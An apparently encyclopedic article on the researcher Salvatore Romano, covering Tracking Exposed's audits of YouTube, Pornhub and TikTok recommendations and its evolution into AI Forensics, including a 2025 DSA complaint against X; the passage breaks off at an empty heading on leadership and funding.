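# Salvatore Romano: from Tracking Exposed to head of research at AI Forensics

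## From social psychology to the study of algorithms

Salvatore Romano is an Italian researcher who studies how online platforms and chatbots behave, working from outside the companies that run them. He is head of research at AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates the algorithms of large technology companies. AI Forensics' *About Us* lists him in that post. The page dates from 2025 or later, since it offers the organisation's 2024 annual report. MozFest's *Salvatore Romano* (2023), a festival speaker page, already gives him the same title. Romano's website also calls him a co-founder, although AI Forensics names only Claudio Agosti and Marc Faddoul as its founders.

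Romano came to the study of algorithms from social psychology, which examines how other people influence what a person thinks and does. *Salvatore Romano*, an entry in the Mozilla Foundation's database of people who work on AI and society, describes his research as combining social psychology with computational social science, which uses computers to analyse social behaviour. He moved into computational social science through Tracking Exposed, a free-software project he joined as a student in Amsterdam.

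### The basic terms of auditing

A recommender algorithm is software that chooses which videos, posts or products a platform shows a user, such as the suggested videos beside a YouTube clip. In *Two cases of algorithmic biases*, a talk at an Italian privacy conference, Romano (2021) cited a figure YouTube gave in 2018 that suggested videos accounted for 70 per cent of viewing time.

Personalisation means that a platform changes what it shows users according to what it has recorded about them. Netflix, for instance, shows different subscribers different thumbnails for the same title. DATACTIVE, the Amsterdam research group where Romano did his internship, used those thumbnails in a lesson on personalisation for Dutch secondary-school pupils.

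An algorithm audit tests how an automated system behaves. Researchers feed the system chosen inputs or record what it shows people. In a very small audit, a researcher could open one YouTube video in two browsers, one with no history and one with a month of football clips in its history, and count the suggestions that appear in both. Agosti (2023) described a similar exercise with a dozen students in *Tracking Exposed Evolution*, his history of the project. The students looked at which suggestions they had in common before YouTube had any data on them, then looked again after it had had time to collect data on their behaviour.

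Any such test needs a record of what the platform showed. Researchers can request this data through an API, an official channel through which a company supplies data or a service to outside software. For example, a researcher's program sends YouTube the identifier of a video, and YouTube returns a list of recommendations. Researchers can also bypass the official channel by scraping, which uses a program to read the code of the page the user sees and copy details such as the title of each suggested video. Scraping records what appeared on the user's screen, while an API returns data that the company has prepared for outsiders.

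Researchers must also decide whose feed to record. In data donation, volunteers let researchers record what a platform shows them. For example, a volunteer installs a browser extension that saves the posts they see while scrolling through Facebook as usual. A sock-puppet account is a test profile that researchers run themselves, by hand or with software. They might open two Facebook profiles, have one like left-wing posts and the other right-wing posts, and compare the feeds.

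In his 2021 talk, Romano contrasted the sock-puppet audit, in which researchers control as many variables as they can, with the crowdsourced audit, in which members of the public all perform the same actions on a platform and record the results. Tracking Exposed calls the crowdsourced kind collaborative observation.

### Tracking Exposed before Romano

EU DisinfoLab's *Know your algorithm* describes Agosti as a self-taught hacker and developer. He became a privacy activist in 2000, when government surveillance worried him more than companies did. Agosti says that by the summer of 2016 he could no longer wait for platforms to reform themselves or for regulators to make them. He believed that algorithms are social policies and that the public should therefore be able to scrutinise them.

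He presented the project that September in an Italian talk on "algorithm reversing", which means working out how a program operates from its output. Alberto Granzotto developed the first browser extension, and the two released it in October 2016 at c-base, a hacker space in Berlin, according to Tracking Exposed's *Accademic Articles*, a list of the group's publications and events. The extension collected posts from Facebook. Tracking Exposed calls it the first worldwide data donation project and says the main difficulty was withstanding Facebook's defences against scraping. The code was free software, so other researchers could reuse and alter it.

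The group's early experiments dealt mostly with elections, including the French election of 2017 and the Italian election of 2018. A report with the World Wide Web Foundation found that Facebook showed people more news about homicides than about femicides. Agosti gives most weight to an investigation in which the centre-left newspaper *La Repubblica* appeared in users' feeds whatever their political leanings or behaviour. He took this as evidence that Facebook kept a list of credible news outlets. He regards a 2021 book by the journalists Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang as confirmation, because it describes secret quality scores that Facebook gave to news publishers. The passage he quotes does show that such scores existed, but it concerns an emergency change to the feed on the day after an election and does not mention *La Repubblica* or Italy. The link between the scores and the Italian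 feeds therefore remains his inference.

Agosti acknowledges that the group's work in these years was limited. It could persuade only a limited number of people to install the extension and could manage only a limited number of test accounts, and scraping yielded only certain types of data. Most members were volunteers, and they could not plan far ahead on the small grants they won.

Money for that came through the University of Amsterdam. DATACTIVE, a research group in the university's media studies department, investigated the politics of big data. Stefania Milan led it and the European Research Council funded it. On 10 September 2018, DATACTIVE announced that the council had also awarded a Proof of Concept grant to a spin-off named Algorithms Exposed, or ALEX. Agosti, by then a research associate there, worked with the postdoctoral researcher Davide Beraldo on a method to make analyses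 of algorithms easier to replicate. The grant let them plan eighteen months ahead and pay a team. They aimed to turn the Tracking Exposed tools into something other researchers could use, and to train those researchers. The group extended its software to YouTube in 2018 and to Pornhub and Amazon in 2019.

### Padova and Amsterdam

The fullest source for Romano's education is *Why Psychologists need New Media Theory*, his short essay on DATACTIVE's blog. In it, he introduces himself as a graduate student of social psychology at the University of Padova who has spent four months with DATACTIVE on an Erasmus internship, a placement abroad under the European Union's exchange scheme. The essay is undated, but DATACTIVE's index of posts lists it under 16 January 2020. His later profiles do not name a degree from Padova or a thesis. The Tech Policy Press profile, *Salvatore Romano*, for example,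 mentions only the doctorate he has since begun in Barcelona.

In Amsterdam he attended the Digital Methods summer school, a two-week course for people who study society through online data. He recalls sessions on the Syrian war, the memes of the American far right, semantic analysis and scraping tools. He does not say which year he attended, but 2019 is by far the most likely, because he goes on to describe "the following months" of work with Tracking Exposed and wrote the essay in January 2020.

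Agosti, Beraldo and Jeroen de Vos of DATACTIVE ran a project at that year's school in which students used the YouTube extension to copy sets of recommended videos. They wanted to know which factors triggered the most personalisation, including language settings, browsing behaviour and earlier views. DATACTIVE reported that the test material included Brexit talks, Gangnam Style and the secret life of octopuses. The report does not list the students, so it is unknown whether Romano took part.

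In December 2019, in one of his early appearances for Tracking Exposed, Romano represented the group at an assembly of Amazon workers from ADL Cobas, a grassroots trade union in the Padova area, together with American activists from Amazon Employees for Climate Justice. According to Tracking Exposed, after a short introduction to the Amazon extension, they discussed how the company's app tracks its employees and whether a union could use data protection law in negotiations.

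### "Why Psychologists need New Media Theory"

Romano wrote the essay to answer Italian colleagues who had asked what a psychologist was doing in a department of media studies. He writes that a single question had occupied him throughout his stay: what should researchers think about before they use the "big data" that digital media make available? He gives four reasons for psychologists to take an interest in new media theory.

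Romano begins by claiming that research through a medium must also be research about that medium. Psychologists may use platform data to study the mind, he says, but they need to know how the platform works to interpret the data. Suppose that people who watch one political video on YouTube tend to watch ten more like it. A psychologist might attribute this to their convictions, but the recommender algorithm might equally have offered them little else. A log of what they watched cannot separate the two explanations without a record of what they could have chosen. Agosti complains that institutes relying on company data ended up analysing how people interact with content, which is a way to study people, not platforms. If Romano is right, even a study of people on a platform has to take the platform into account.

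His next reason is practical. Researchers usually have to build their own tools, or adapt someone else's, because nobody has asked exactly their question before. They then have to keep the tools up to date, sometimes while a company tries to obstruct independent research, and a fashionable new platform may appear every year. The Facebook extension shows how much work this takes. Tracking Exposed maintained it for five years before stopping at the end of 2021. Few psychology departments could do this much work alone, which is perhaps a stronger argument for shared tools like those ALEX was developing than for every psychologist building their own.

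The third argument, about the reliability of data, bears most on his later career. Romano writes that in questionnaires and experiments, the investigator creates the sample and ensures that the experimental conditions hold, which keeps measurement error mostly under control. Researchers who take data from a source such as Facebook's API did not record the data themselves, and it lacks an experimental setting. The company may also introduce distortions when it standardises the data, and researchers cannot monitor them. Agosti had made the political version of this point in May 2019, when Facebook announced that it would share some data with academics. "Don't be fooled," he wrote on Twitter, "it is not a gift."

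The comparison is too generous to the older methods. People who fill in questionnaires misremember what they did and adjust their answers to look better. Laboratory samples often consist of students, and people may behave differently in a laboratory than at home. Platform data have advantages here because they record what large numbers of people did with no experimenter present. Romano accepts part of this when he writes that such data make it possible to trace large collective dynamics down to single interactions. He therefore cannot easily claim that company data contain more error than questionnaires do.

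The argument holds up well if he claims that the error is harder to check. The author of a questionnaire can reword an item, ask the same question twice or draw a new sample. An experimenter can assign people to conditions at random, so that unmeasured differences even out on average. A researcher with a file from an API can do none of this to the original data collection, and may not know what the company left out.

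Tracking Exposed, for example, compared the recommendations that YouTube reported through its API with those the group scraped from users' screens. Agosti says only a small share matched, though he gives no figure. The mismatch doesn't prove that the API was wrong, since a list not tailored to any particular user would differ from a personalised one even if both were accurate. But a psychologist who assumed that the official list showed what people saw would have been mistaken, and could not have discovered the error from the list alone. One slide in Romano's 2021 talk was headed "Why you can't trust API".

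He proposes that researchers create their databases independently, which restores only some of the control they would have in a laboratory. Data donors are volunteers, and Agosti told EU DisinfoLab that his tool was helpful for skilled users but not yet accessible to ordinary ones, so donors were probably more comfortable with software than most people. A well-drawn questionnaire sample would represent the public better. Sock-puppet accounts come much closer to an experiment, because the researcher can give two profiles identical histories and vary one thing. But no real person uses these accounts, so researchers can't learn from them how people react to what the platform shows, which is usually what a social psychologist wants to know.

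Independent collection also does not correct distortions that arise before anyone collects the data. A user may press "like" out of agreement, amusement or politeness, and the recorded like is the same whether a researcher gets it from an API or a scraper. Only knowledge of the medium helps with these distortions. Romano seems to see this, since he asks for both independent databases and enough familiarity with the medium to reduce misunderstandings.

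His last argument is that platforms use psychological theory to design products that hold people's attention and raise profits, while psychologists very rarely use the platforms' data to improve psychology. He also describes targeted advertising that escalates into psychological manipulation, a strong charge for which the essay gives no evidence. The imbalance between platforms and psychologists is plausible, and his earlier points partly explain it. The companies own the records and can run whatever experiments they like, while outsiders must build tools and struggle to keep them working. He wants academic psychologists to do independent, public research into the effects of these platforms, so that the companies' analyses of themselves are not the only ones available.

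He suggests three places to start. The first is the hidden effects of Facebook's "dark patterns", interface designs that steer people into doing things they did not intend. The second is the emotional pull of apps such as Tinder, which researchers could explore through invented profiles called "research personas". The third is a graphical representation of how YouTube personalises its suggestions, which he had already started working on. According to Tracking Exposed, in the month the essay appeared Romano gave a tutorial on the YouTube extension at the Digital Methods winter school in Amsterdam and, with Beraldo, coordinated a student project on YouTube's recommendations about Brexit.

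## Studies with volunteers and test accounts at Tracking Exposed

Romano's work on YouTube began in the summer of 2019 with a summer-school project. Slides by Agosti, Beraldo and colleagues (2019) list him among its twelve members. Six months later he was running such projects himself, starting with the one on Brexit. Tracking Exposed's *Analysis & Publications* also credits him as a coordinator of the next one, at the Amsterdam winter school of January 2021. He spoke for the group in a documentary about Amazon on the Italian broadcaster RAI in December 2019, and in a radio interview in Cologne in late summer 2020, ahead of a Berlin workshop called "smash the filter bubble". He co-wrote two academic papers from these years, one on YouTube and one on Pornhub.

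In his 2023 history of the project, Agosti writes that the group pioneered new methods of analysis, "particularly with the arrival of our Head of Research Salvatore Romano". He does not say which methods were Romano's. Agosti also writes that about 250 researchers learned the group's methods at the training weeks it had held twice a year since 2019.

### The COVID-19 test on YouTube

Tracking Exposed's *Quick tour on YouTube algorithm* (2019) reports that YouTube suggested mostly the same videos to ten students when they used newly installed browsers. When they switched to their everyday browsers, logged in to Google, most of the suggested videos were each shown to only one student. Suggestions also varied with viewing time. After 20 seconds of CNN or Fox News, the CNN viewers had three suggestions in common that the Fox viewers did not get, while the Fox viewers had no such suggestions.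 After two minutes, the CNN viewers had eleven and the Fox viewers had six.

With collaborative observation, the group took this exercise out of the classroom. On 25 March 2020 Tracking Exposed asked anyone willing to install its extension and do the following before the end of the next day:

1. Open the YouTube homepage, scroll down and close it.
2. Open a BBC video about COVID-19 in Chinese, scroll down, wait ten seconds and close it.
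3. Do the same with BBC videos in Spanish, English, Portuguese and Arabic.
4. Open the homepage again, scroll down and close it.

Volunteers could take part with or without logging in to YouTube. The team chose the BBC because it wanted an equally trustworthy source in all five languages. The team suspected that YouTube was removing conspiracy theories about the virus less thoroughly in other languages than in English.

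According to *YTTREX* (Sanna, Romano and colleagues, 2020), the extension copied each page's code and sent it to a server, which extracted the title, publisher, length, age and view count of every suggested video. It also recorded the browser's language, whether the volunteer was logged in, and whether YouTube had labelled a video "recommended for you". Each browser had a pseudonym, and the tool collected no email addresses or Google profiles. The team analysed the first 20 suggestions on each page, which is how many YouTube loads by default. On the same day, it requested 50 related videos for each of the five BBC clips from YouTube's API.

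Sixty-eight people took part. Of all the videos that YouTube suggested to them, 57 per cent appeared only once and about 17 per cent appeared more than five times. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (one item has everything), was above 0.5 for the number of times YouTube suggested each video, but only about 0.2 for the number of videos each person received. The uneven pattern was therefore not caused by a few volunteers collecting far more suggestions than the rest. For logged-in users, only 11 per cent of the suggested videos were also in the API's lists.

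Sanna and colleagues conclude that filter bubbles exist on YouTube. They use the term for any direct effect of personalisation, as opposed to echo chambers, which users create through their own choices. By that definition, people are in filter bubbles if they get different lists because of who they are. Eli Pariser, who popularised the phrase in a 2011 book, used it to warn that personalisation gives people more of the same and so narrows the range of views they meet. The experiment cannot test Pariser's claim, because the authors considered their sample too small to analyse what the videos contained.

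The 57 per cent is also less dramatic than it sounds, because it is a share of distinct videos, not of suggestions. *WEtest YOUtube* (2020), Tracking Exposed's plain-language summary, counts more than 800 one-off videos. If all 68 volunteers opened all five clips and saw 20 suggestions beside each, they saw 6,800 suggestions, and the one-off videos made up about 12 per cent of them. On this rough estimate, most suggestions were for videos that came up more than once.

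The team also did not measure how much of the variation was chance. The question of how to tell personalisation from randomness had already appeared in the 2019 slides. To answer it, researchers would need to open the same video several times in the same browser, so that they could compare one person's lists with each other before comparing them with anyone else's. The team did find some videos that YouTube suggested only to people with English-language browsers, which is better evidence of personalisation because it ties the difference to a known trait.

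The suspicion about languages remained untested, but a much larger volunteer project by the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, later gave it some support. According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Findings*, 37,380 YouTube users joined the project and used an extension to report videos they regretted watching. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* gives a rate of 17.5 reports per 10,000 videos watched in countries where English is not the main language, compared with 11.0 in English-speaking countries. Misleading or harmful pandemic videos were especially common among the non-English reports. The volunteers judged the videos themselves, so some of the gap could arise because people in different countries object to different things.

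### Pornhub

The YouTube test was the group's second collaborative observation. The first, in January 2020, was of Pornhub. Agosti and Giulia Corona, a student at the Politecnico di Milano, had built an extension for the site. Corona, Romano and Agosti produced the slides on the results, and the final report lists five people by first name, including Salvatore.

Tracking Exposed had already tested Pornhub with its own profiles, but these could not reflect the variety of real users. It therefore invited strangers, partly through Reddit forums on privacy and on Italian computing, to follow the same six steps within 24 hours. They opened the homepage, the page of personal recommendations, a video that had been on the site for 11 years, the recommendations again, a video from the day before, and the homepage again. More than a hundred people took part, and the team kept the 87 complete sequences.

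Pornhub showed everyone the same eight suggestions beside the old video. The suggestions beside the new video fell into eight groups by topic, and the group a person saw depended on the time of day. One volunteer who did the sequence twice got one group just after midnight and another at three in the afternoon. The homepage and the recommendations hardly changed between the first visit and the second. The team reported no major finding and guessed that Pornhub might still have been trying out suggestions for the new video.

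The modest result matters for the YouTube study. Someone who compared two volunteers' lists without considering when each was recorded would have attributed the difference to personalisation, when much of it came from the hour. The volunteers in the YouTube study also took part at different times, over as long as two days. The extension recorded those times, but Sanna and colleagues broke down their results by language and login status, not by hour.

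The group used test accounts again for an academic paper on Pornhub. *The platformization of gender and sexual identities* (Rama, Bainotti et al., 2022) examines whether the site's recommendations reinforce heteronormativity, the assumption that heterosexuality and conventional gender roles are the norm. Romano is the last of its eight authors, three of them from the University of Milan and three, including him, from Tracking Exposed. The volunteers' data was too scattered to support firm conclusions, so the paper uses it only as background.

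The researchers first collected 1,600 copies of the homepage without logging in, to learn how its sections worked. They then created ten accounts, one for each answer Pornhub offered when it asked users who they were, including "Male", "Female", "Couple", "Non-Binary" and "None". For all ten, they selected an interest in "Girls" and left other preferences blank. Over a week in February 2021, software saved 490 homepages with 51 videos each, producing 24,990 records, many of them repeats.

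Three of the homepage's five sections were the same for every account, and the two personalised sections differed. In "Recommended for You", the accounts for men, women, couples, male same-sex couples and "Other" received largely the same videos. The accounts for trans women, trans men, non-binary people and female same-sex couples formed a second group, though some videos went to only one of these four. They did not have the other personalised section. Some of the first group's recommendations came from production companies' channels, but none of the second group's did. The account marked "None" did not fit either group.

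The authors read this as evidence that Pornhub separates users who conform to conventional gender categories from those who do not. The split is clear in their data, but the 24,990 records come from only ten accounts, one per identity, so a quirk of the "None" account, for example, would show up in every homepage it loaded. They ran a second round with new accounts a month later, which would have checked for this, but Pornhub had changed its homepage by then and they set those data aside. They also write that the site never tailors recommendations to declared sexual interest. The main test did not examine this, since it held interest constant, and the claim is hard to reconcile with their observation that the missing section was present for accounts interested in men or in both sexes.

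### Brexit and the US election at the winter schools

At the winter schools, students trained the test accounts by hand. In a four-day project in January 2020, they tested whether YouTube's recommendations diverge for people on opposite sides of Brexit. *TREXIT* (Altmaier, Beraldo et al., 2020) does not give the number of profiles. Tracking Exposed mentions ten researchers, each of whom could have run several.

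The students started with cookie-free browsers and set the language to British English. Half of them watched five videos from *The Guardian* and the other half watched five from *The Sun*. Everyone then opened the same Brexit video, which the team considered non-partisan. They repeated the test from clean browsers with *The Mirror* and *The Telegraph*. The extension saved the first 20 suggestions after each step. The team treated profiles trained on *The Sun* and *The Telegraph* as Leave supporters and the others as Remain supporters.

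YouTube's suggestions for the two sides had significantly less in common after five videos than after one. The researchers call this progressive polarisation and found it was stronger on the Leave side. YouTube recommended mainstream outlets far more often than channels that started online, so they did not find a shift towards fringe channels.

Some of the drift may have little to do with Brexit. Profiles trained on *The Sun* got speeches by Nigel Farage, but also stories about the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, which can appeal to Remain voters too. Because each profile watched only one newspaper's channel, the test cannot separate a response to politics from a response to the newspaper's general style. The researchers acknowledge that the chosen videos varied in age and tone, and they suggest that later studies try to "confuse" the algorithm with videos meant for the opposing audience.

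The January 2021 project studied search results instead of suggestions. Romano, Beraldo, Giovanni Rossetti and Leonardo Sanna led 30 participants, but technical problems left usable data from about nine conservative and nine progressive profiles. Each participant watched six videos from channels on one side of American politics and then searched for "American Elections", "Coronavirus" and, as a control, "New Year" (Sotic, Da Rosa et al., *FilterTube*, 2021).

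For the election search, progressive profiles got mostly mainstream media, while conservative profiles also got many channels that exist only on YouTube, most of which they had watched during training. The two groups' coronavirus results differed less. Mainstream outlets dominated the first 20 results for both, which the authors attribute to a deliberate effort by YouTube to favour verified information. Earlier searches also affected later ones, so election videos turned up under "Coronavirus" and coronavirus videos under "New Year".

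The paper's abstract reports some evidence of filter bubbles, but its discussion section describes the results as insufficient to prove that they exist, because all users saw some of the same results and the personalised ones mostly came lower down. The cautious reading is better because the conservative group scrolled further than the progressive group, and results became more personalised the further a user scrolled. Comparisons of everything the two groups collected therefore exaggerate the difference between them. The charts limited to the first 20 results avoid this problem, and they still show a political split for the election search.

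The winter-school profiles started out much alike, but the volunteers in the COVID-19 test differed in country, language and years of viewing history all at once. Sanna and colleagues therefore recommend using invented profiles to study particular influences, such as political preference, and volunteers to show that personalisation happens at all.

A test profile that has watched six videos in one sitting has almost no viewing history, and the 2019 students saw how much more YouTube personalised their real accounts. Volunteers' accounts have that history, but people who answer a call on a privacy forum may be unusually careful to block tracking, so a study of them could understate what happens to everyone else. The group didn't ask anyone in either kind of study what they believed before and after, so "polarisation" in these reports refers to growing differences between lists of videos rather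 than between people's views.

### The wider evidence on filter bubbles

Researchers already disagreed about YouTube's recommendations when the winter schools took place. Altmaier and colleagues contrast two studies. A 2019 study by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and others supported the idea that recommendations can lead users towards radical channels, while Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev found that YouTube favoured mainstream content. Critics objected that Ledwich and Zaitsev had not logged in and so had missed personalisation. Ribeiro's team had also missed personalisation and acknowledged this. Sotic and colleagues add that scholars such as Axel Bruns doubted the whole idea of filter bubbles, while Jonas Kaiser and Adrian Rauchfleisch found in 2020 that YouTube's channel recommendations clustered like-minded channels together.

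Muhammad Haroon and colleagues later used a similar design on a far larger scale, running 100,000 test accounts for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). YouTube recommended politically congenial videos to partisan accounts, and increasingly so to right-leaning ones as they followed its recommendations. However, the recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme, and at most 2.5 per cent came from channels the researchers classed as problematic. The students, using a few dozen browsers at most, had seen a similar political tilt without a general shift towards fringe videos.

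Studies of real people give less support to the stronger fears about YouTube's recommendations. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), Annie Chen and colleagues tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans. A small group who already held strong racial and gender resentments accounted for most viewing of alternative and extremist channels, and people who did not subscribe to these channels rarely saw recommendations for them. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Naijia Liu and colleagues showed nearly 9,000 participants balanced or slanted recommendations on a site that resembled YouTube and found little effect on their policy views. Participants used the site only briefly, so the experiments don't show what years of slanted recommendations might do.

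### TikTok in Russia

In 2022 the group used scraping and test accounts to study what people in Russia could see on TikTok after the invasion of Ukraine. It published three reports between March and August. Romano appears by name in Tracking Exposed's press release for the first, but Agosti credits all three to the whole team, so it is unclear which parts of the work Romano did.

On 6 March TikTok announced that it would suspend livestreaming and new uploads from Russia, because a new Russian law threatened prison for people who called the invasion a war. Tracking Exposed's *TikTok content restriction in Russia* (2022) examined how the conflict had changed what users there saw. According to Euronews (2022), the group found that TikTok had gone much further than it had announced and blocked 95 per cent of the videos previously available in the country. TikTok itself had cut off accounts based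 abroad, whereas Russian internet providers had blocked Facebook and Twitter. The 95 per cent is a share of all available videos, so it does not measure how much of their usual viewing Russians lost, which depends on how much of it had been foreign.

TikTok had not explained the block when the report came out, and it declined to comment to *WIRED*. In the *WIRED* article *TikTok's Black Box Obscures Its Role in Russia's War*, Simonite (2022) contrasted the company's public announcement about uploads with its relative silence about foreign accounts.

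In its second report, Tracking Exposed found that people in Russia could still post between 7 and 24 March despite the upload ban, partly through a loophole and partly because TikTok briefly lifted the ban on its web version. In the group's sample of war-related videos from after the ban, 93.5 per cent supported the war and 6.5 per cent opposed it, a ratio of about 14 to one. The group said this was ten times the earlier ratio, which implies fewer than 1.5 pro-war videos for every anti-war one before the ban.

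Tracking Exposed blamed the change on TikTok's failure to enforce the ban properly. The loopholes did let pro-war accounts keep posting, but the new law could also explain why anti-war videos disappeared. Russians who opposed the war now risked prison for saying so, and many would probably have stopped posting even if TikTok had never announced a ban. The numbers show how one-sided the new videos became, but not how much of the responsibility lies with TikTok and how much with the state.

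TikTok closed the gaps on 25 March, ten days after the first report. Agosti says the group's scrutiny forced the company to change or clarify its policy each time, and that the reports prompted six US senators to write to TikTok's chief executive. The dates fit his account of the upload ban, but TikTok had announced the ban before the group published anything, so the company had its own reasons to enforce it.

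By August the group had found that new videos from Russian accounts were still reaching users in Russia and Europe through the For You page, TikTok's main feed of recommendations, despite the ban and a further policy update on 30 June, according to Euronews' *TikTok is still promoting banned Russian content to users says report* (2022). Marc Faddoul, who had joined Tracking Exposed after studying YouTube's recommendations at Berkeley, explained in Mozilla's *One year of holding TikTok accountable* that a video could look blocked to anyone who visited its creator's page while TikTok went on recommending it. The group called this "shadow promotion", a play on "shadow banning", in which a platform hides a person's posts without telling them.

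The group had not seen this during its first two investigations, so something had changed at TikTok between the spring and the summer. Although the name suggests that the company meant to promote the videos, a mistake could have had the same result if TikTok's engineers had applied the block to profile pages and forgotten the recommendation feed. An outside test can show that banned videos were reaching people, but explaining why requires evidence from inside the company.

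## How Tracking Exposed became AI Forensics

Tracking Exposed closed in 2023 and passed most of its research to AI Forensics, though AI Forensics dates its own founding to 2021. Agosti writes in his closing account, published on 10 May 2023, that the collective ended at the beginning of that year and completed its transition to AI Forensics in May. AI Forensics' *Annual Report 2023* also places the change in 2023 and describes it as a rebranding, with a new look, a new website and a newsletter.

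Outside sources repeat the earlier date. UIA's *Artificial Intelligence Forensics (AI Forensics)*, an entry in a yearbook of international organisations, gives 2021. So does NGI's *Digital detectives*, an EU internet programme's interview with AI Forensics' head of funding. Job4good's *AI Forensics*, a profile on an Italian job site, gives 1 January 2021, but the day and month might have been entered by someone who knew only the year. All three sources probably got the date from AI Forensics, so they do not confirm it independently.

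The dates are consistent if the founders set up a non-profit in 2021 but kept publishing as Tracking Exposed until 2023. Agosti's thanks to his contributors suggest this, because he divides the project into a "hacktivist experiment" from 2016 to 2018, an academic phase from 2018 to 2021 and, after that, "the NGO path". The 2022 reports on TikTok in Russia were still published under the old name. But none of these sources cites a registration record or statutes, so 2021 may instead be the year the founders began to work as a team.

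### Agosti's reasons for closing the project

By 2022 Tracking Exposed was doing research, building tools, training researchers, contributing to policy, preparing lawsuits and developing an alternative to YouTube's recommendations. Agosti writes that this experimenting taught the group what worked, but also left it pursuing too many things. The field had also grown too broad for a small team to keep up with. Several organisations now ran their own data donation programmes, and researchers could specialise in subjects such as gig work or content policy.

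Lawsuits had also disappointed Agosti. By 2019 the group had more evidence of violations than it could publish, and publishing it did not change what the platforms did. The group began preparing cases under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and got funding for them from the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports digital rights litigation. One was against Pornhub and the other against a gig-work platform that Agosti does not name. After two years he considered the results inconclusive. He writes that the group could easily find a violation, but by the time it had documented one for a court, the platform had changed and a new violation had appeared.

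This is a good argument against using lawsuits to stop a harm quickly, but a weaker one against lawsuits in general, because a company can remain liable for what its software did last year, and a judgment can set a rule for later versions. Agosti's experience also covers only two cases, and the one against Pornhub was still under way when he wrote.

He contrasts the lawsuits with the TikTok reports, which the group wrote for the press and policymakers with help from a communications consultant, Louise Doherty. *The Washington Post*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Guardian* covered the reports. Agosti says they also helped lead to the 2023 congressional hearings on TikTok. This claim is harder to support, because Congress already had other worries about TikTok, including its Chinese ownership and handling of Americans' data.

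### What left and what stayed

Agosti had begun researching delivery riders in 2019 with the lawyer Stefano Rossetti. The riders' apps run on phones, and Agosti says researchers cannot study them with sock-puppet accounts. The group therefore sent riders a questionnaire about the violations they faced and used the answers to decide where to look. In October 2023 he announced that this work had become the Reverse Engineering Task Force, an informal group that helps unions expose surveillance and discrimination by gig-work platforms.

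StopDataPorn, a separate campaign, took over the legal action against Pornhub. Alessandro Polidoro, a newly qualified lawyer, had joined the group in 2021 and worked on the argument that Pornhub's profiling violates Article 22 of the GDPR. That article restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement, but only if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A court would therefore need evidence that Pornhub sorts its users, and would also have to accept that a list of recommended videos affects someone that seriously.

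The Hermes Center, an Italian digital rights organisation, took over Makhno, a tool it had created with Tracking Exposed in 2022 using money from Mozilla. Makhno checks whether a post or video is still available, and in which countries, so that creators and researchers can document removals and regional blocks.

YouChoose, the alternative to YouTube's recommendations, let creators choose which videos appeared after their own. Its future was less clear. The group kept it as a proof of concept because its members knew more about research than about marketing a product. Agosti invites funders to develop it further within AI Forensics, but later in the same account he writes that AI Forensics will not pursue alternative platforms and that he will continue that work himself.

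AI Forensics continued Tracking Exposed's auditing and free software work. During 2023 it extended its automated test accounts from web browsers to phones and added Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to the services it could test. It also wrote scrapers for Amazon, Pornhub and XVideos, so it kept studying pornography sites after it gave up the lawsuit.

Romano also continued to distrust APIs, partly because they leave out data that researchers need to study recommendations, according to the 2023 annual report. AI Forensics has nevertheless accepted a €160,000 grant to try the official route to data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to the European AI & Society Fund's *15 new grantees to hold governments, employers and tech companies accountable*. Article 40 gives researchers a right to request data from very large platforms and search engines, which the 2022 EU law also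 obliges to assess and reduce risks to society.

### Lawsuits and complaints to regulators

Agosti wrote in 2023 that AI Forensics "won't pursue litigation" but would gladly give specialist legal organisations its expertise and evidence. In its 2023 annual report, the organisation likewise offers its expertise to partners who use strategic litigation, meaning lawsuits that aim to change law or policy beyond the case at hand. On its home page, *Looking behind the code*, AI Forensics claims a "tangible impact" on such cases. MozFest described Romano in 2023 as producing reports for strategic litigation, and Romano lists litigation among the uses of his research. Neither he nor AI Forensics names a case on these pages, so the extent of his contribution is unknown.

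In July 2025 AI Forensics became a complainant itself. Earlier that year its researcher Paul Bouchaud had exported their own personal data from X, formerly Twitter, and found that an advertiser had targeted them as someone on the far right. Cesarano recounts this in *Grantee Spotlight*, written for Civitates, one of AI Forensics' funders. Bouchaud then looked for similar cases in X's ad repository, a public archive of ads that the DSA requires the company to keep.

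CDT Europe's *Suspected Violations by 𝕏 of Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act* (2025), the complainants' joint statement, says, for example, that McDonald's had excluded users who engaged with keywords related to its own trade union, antidepressants or suicide, and that TotalEnergies had excluded those who engaged with keywords related to environmentalist politicians. Article 26(3) bans advertising based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions. AI Forensics, the digital rights network EDRi and seven other organisations filed their complaint on 14 July with the national authorities in France, Germany and the Netherlands, according to EDRi's *Civil society files joint DSA complaint against X* (2025).

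The complainants' hardest task is to show that keywords reveal sensitive facts about a person. EDRi writes that Shein targeted users "interested in French far-left politics", whereas the joint statement refers only to users who had engaged with keywords related to French politics. People can engage with a post about a politician to attack him. Bouchaud had been researching political extremism and was apparently targeted as a sympathiser by mistake. The complainants could reply that an advertiser who excludes people over the word "antidepressant" is sorting them by health, even if it misclassifies some of them.

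In a complaint of this kind, the complainants ask a regulator to investigate. The regulator decides whether to do so and whether to fine the company, by up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Because such a complaint is not a lawsuit, AI Forensics has kept to Agosti's statement, but it still faces the kind of delays that put him off the courts. In *We can have retaliation against us*, a 2026 interview for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Faddoul told Ströbele Romero that when his organisation gives regulators evidence, it learns only that they have received it. It does not know what a case contains or when a decision will come.

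AI Forensics still faces legal risk even though it avoids lawsuits. Faddoul said that after the EU fined X, the US Department of Justice obtained the case file from X and leaked it with AI Forensics' names visible. The Commission offers no help if someone takes legal action against AI Forensics in response, so he wants the EU to create legal protection for public-interest research.

### Leadership and funding

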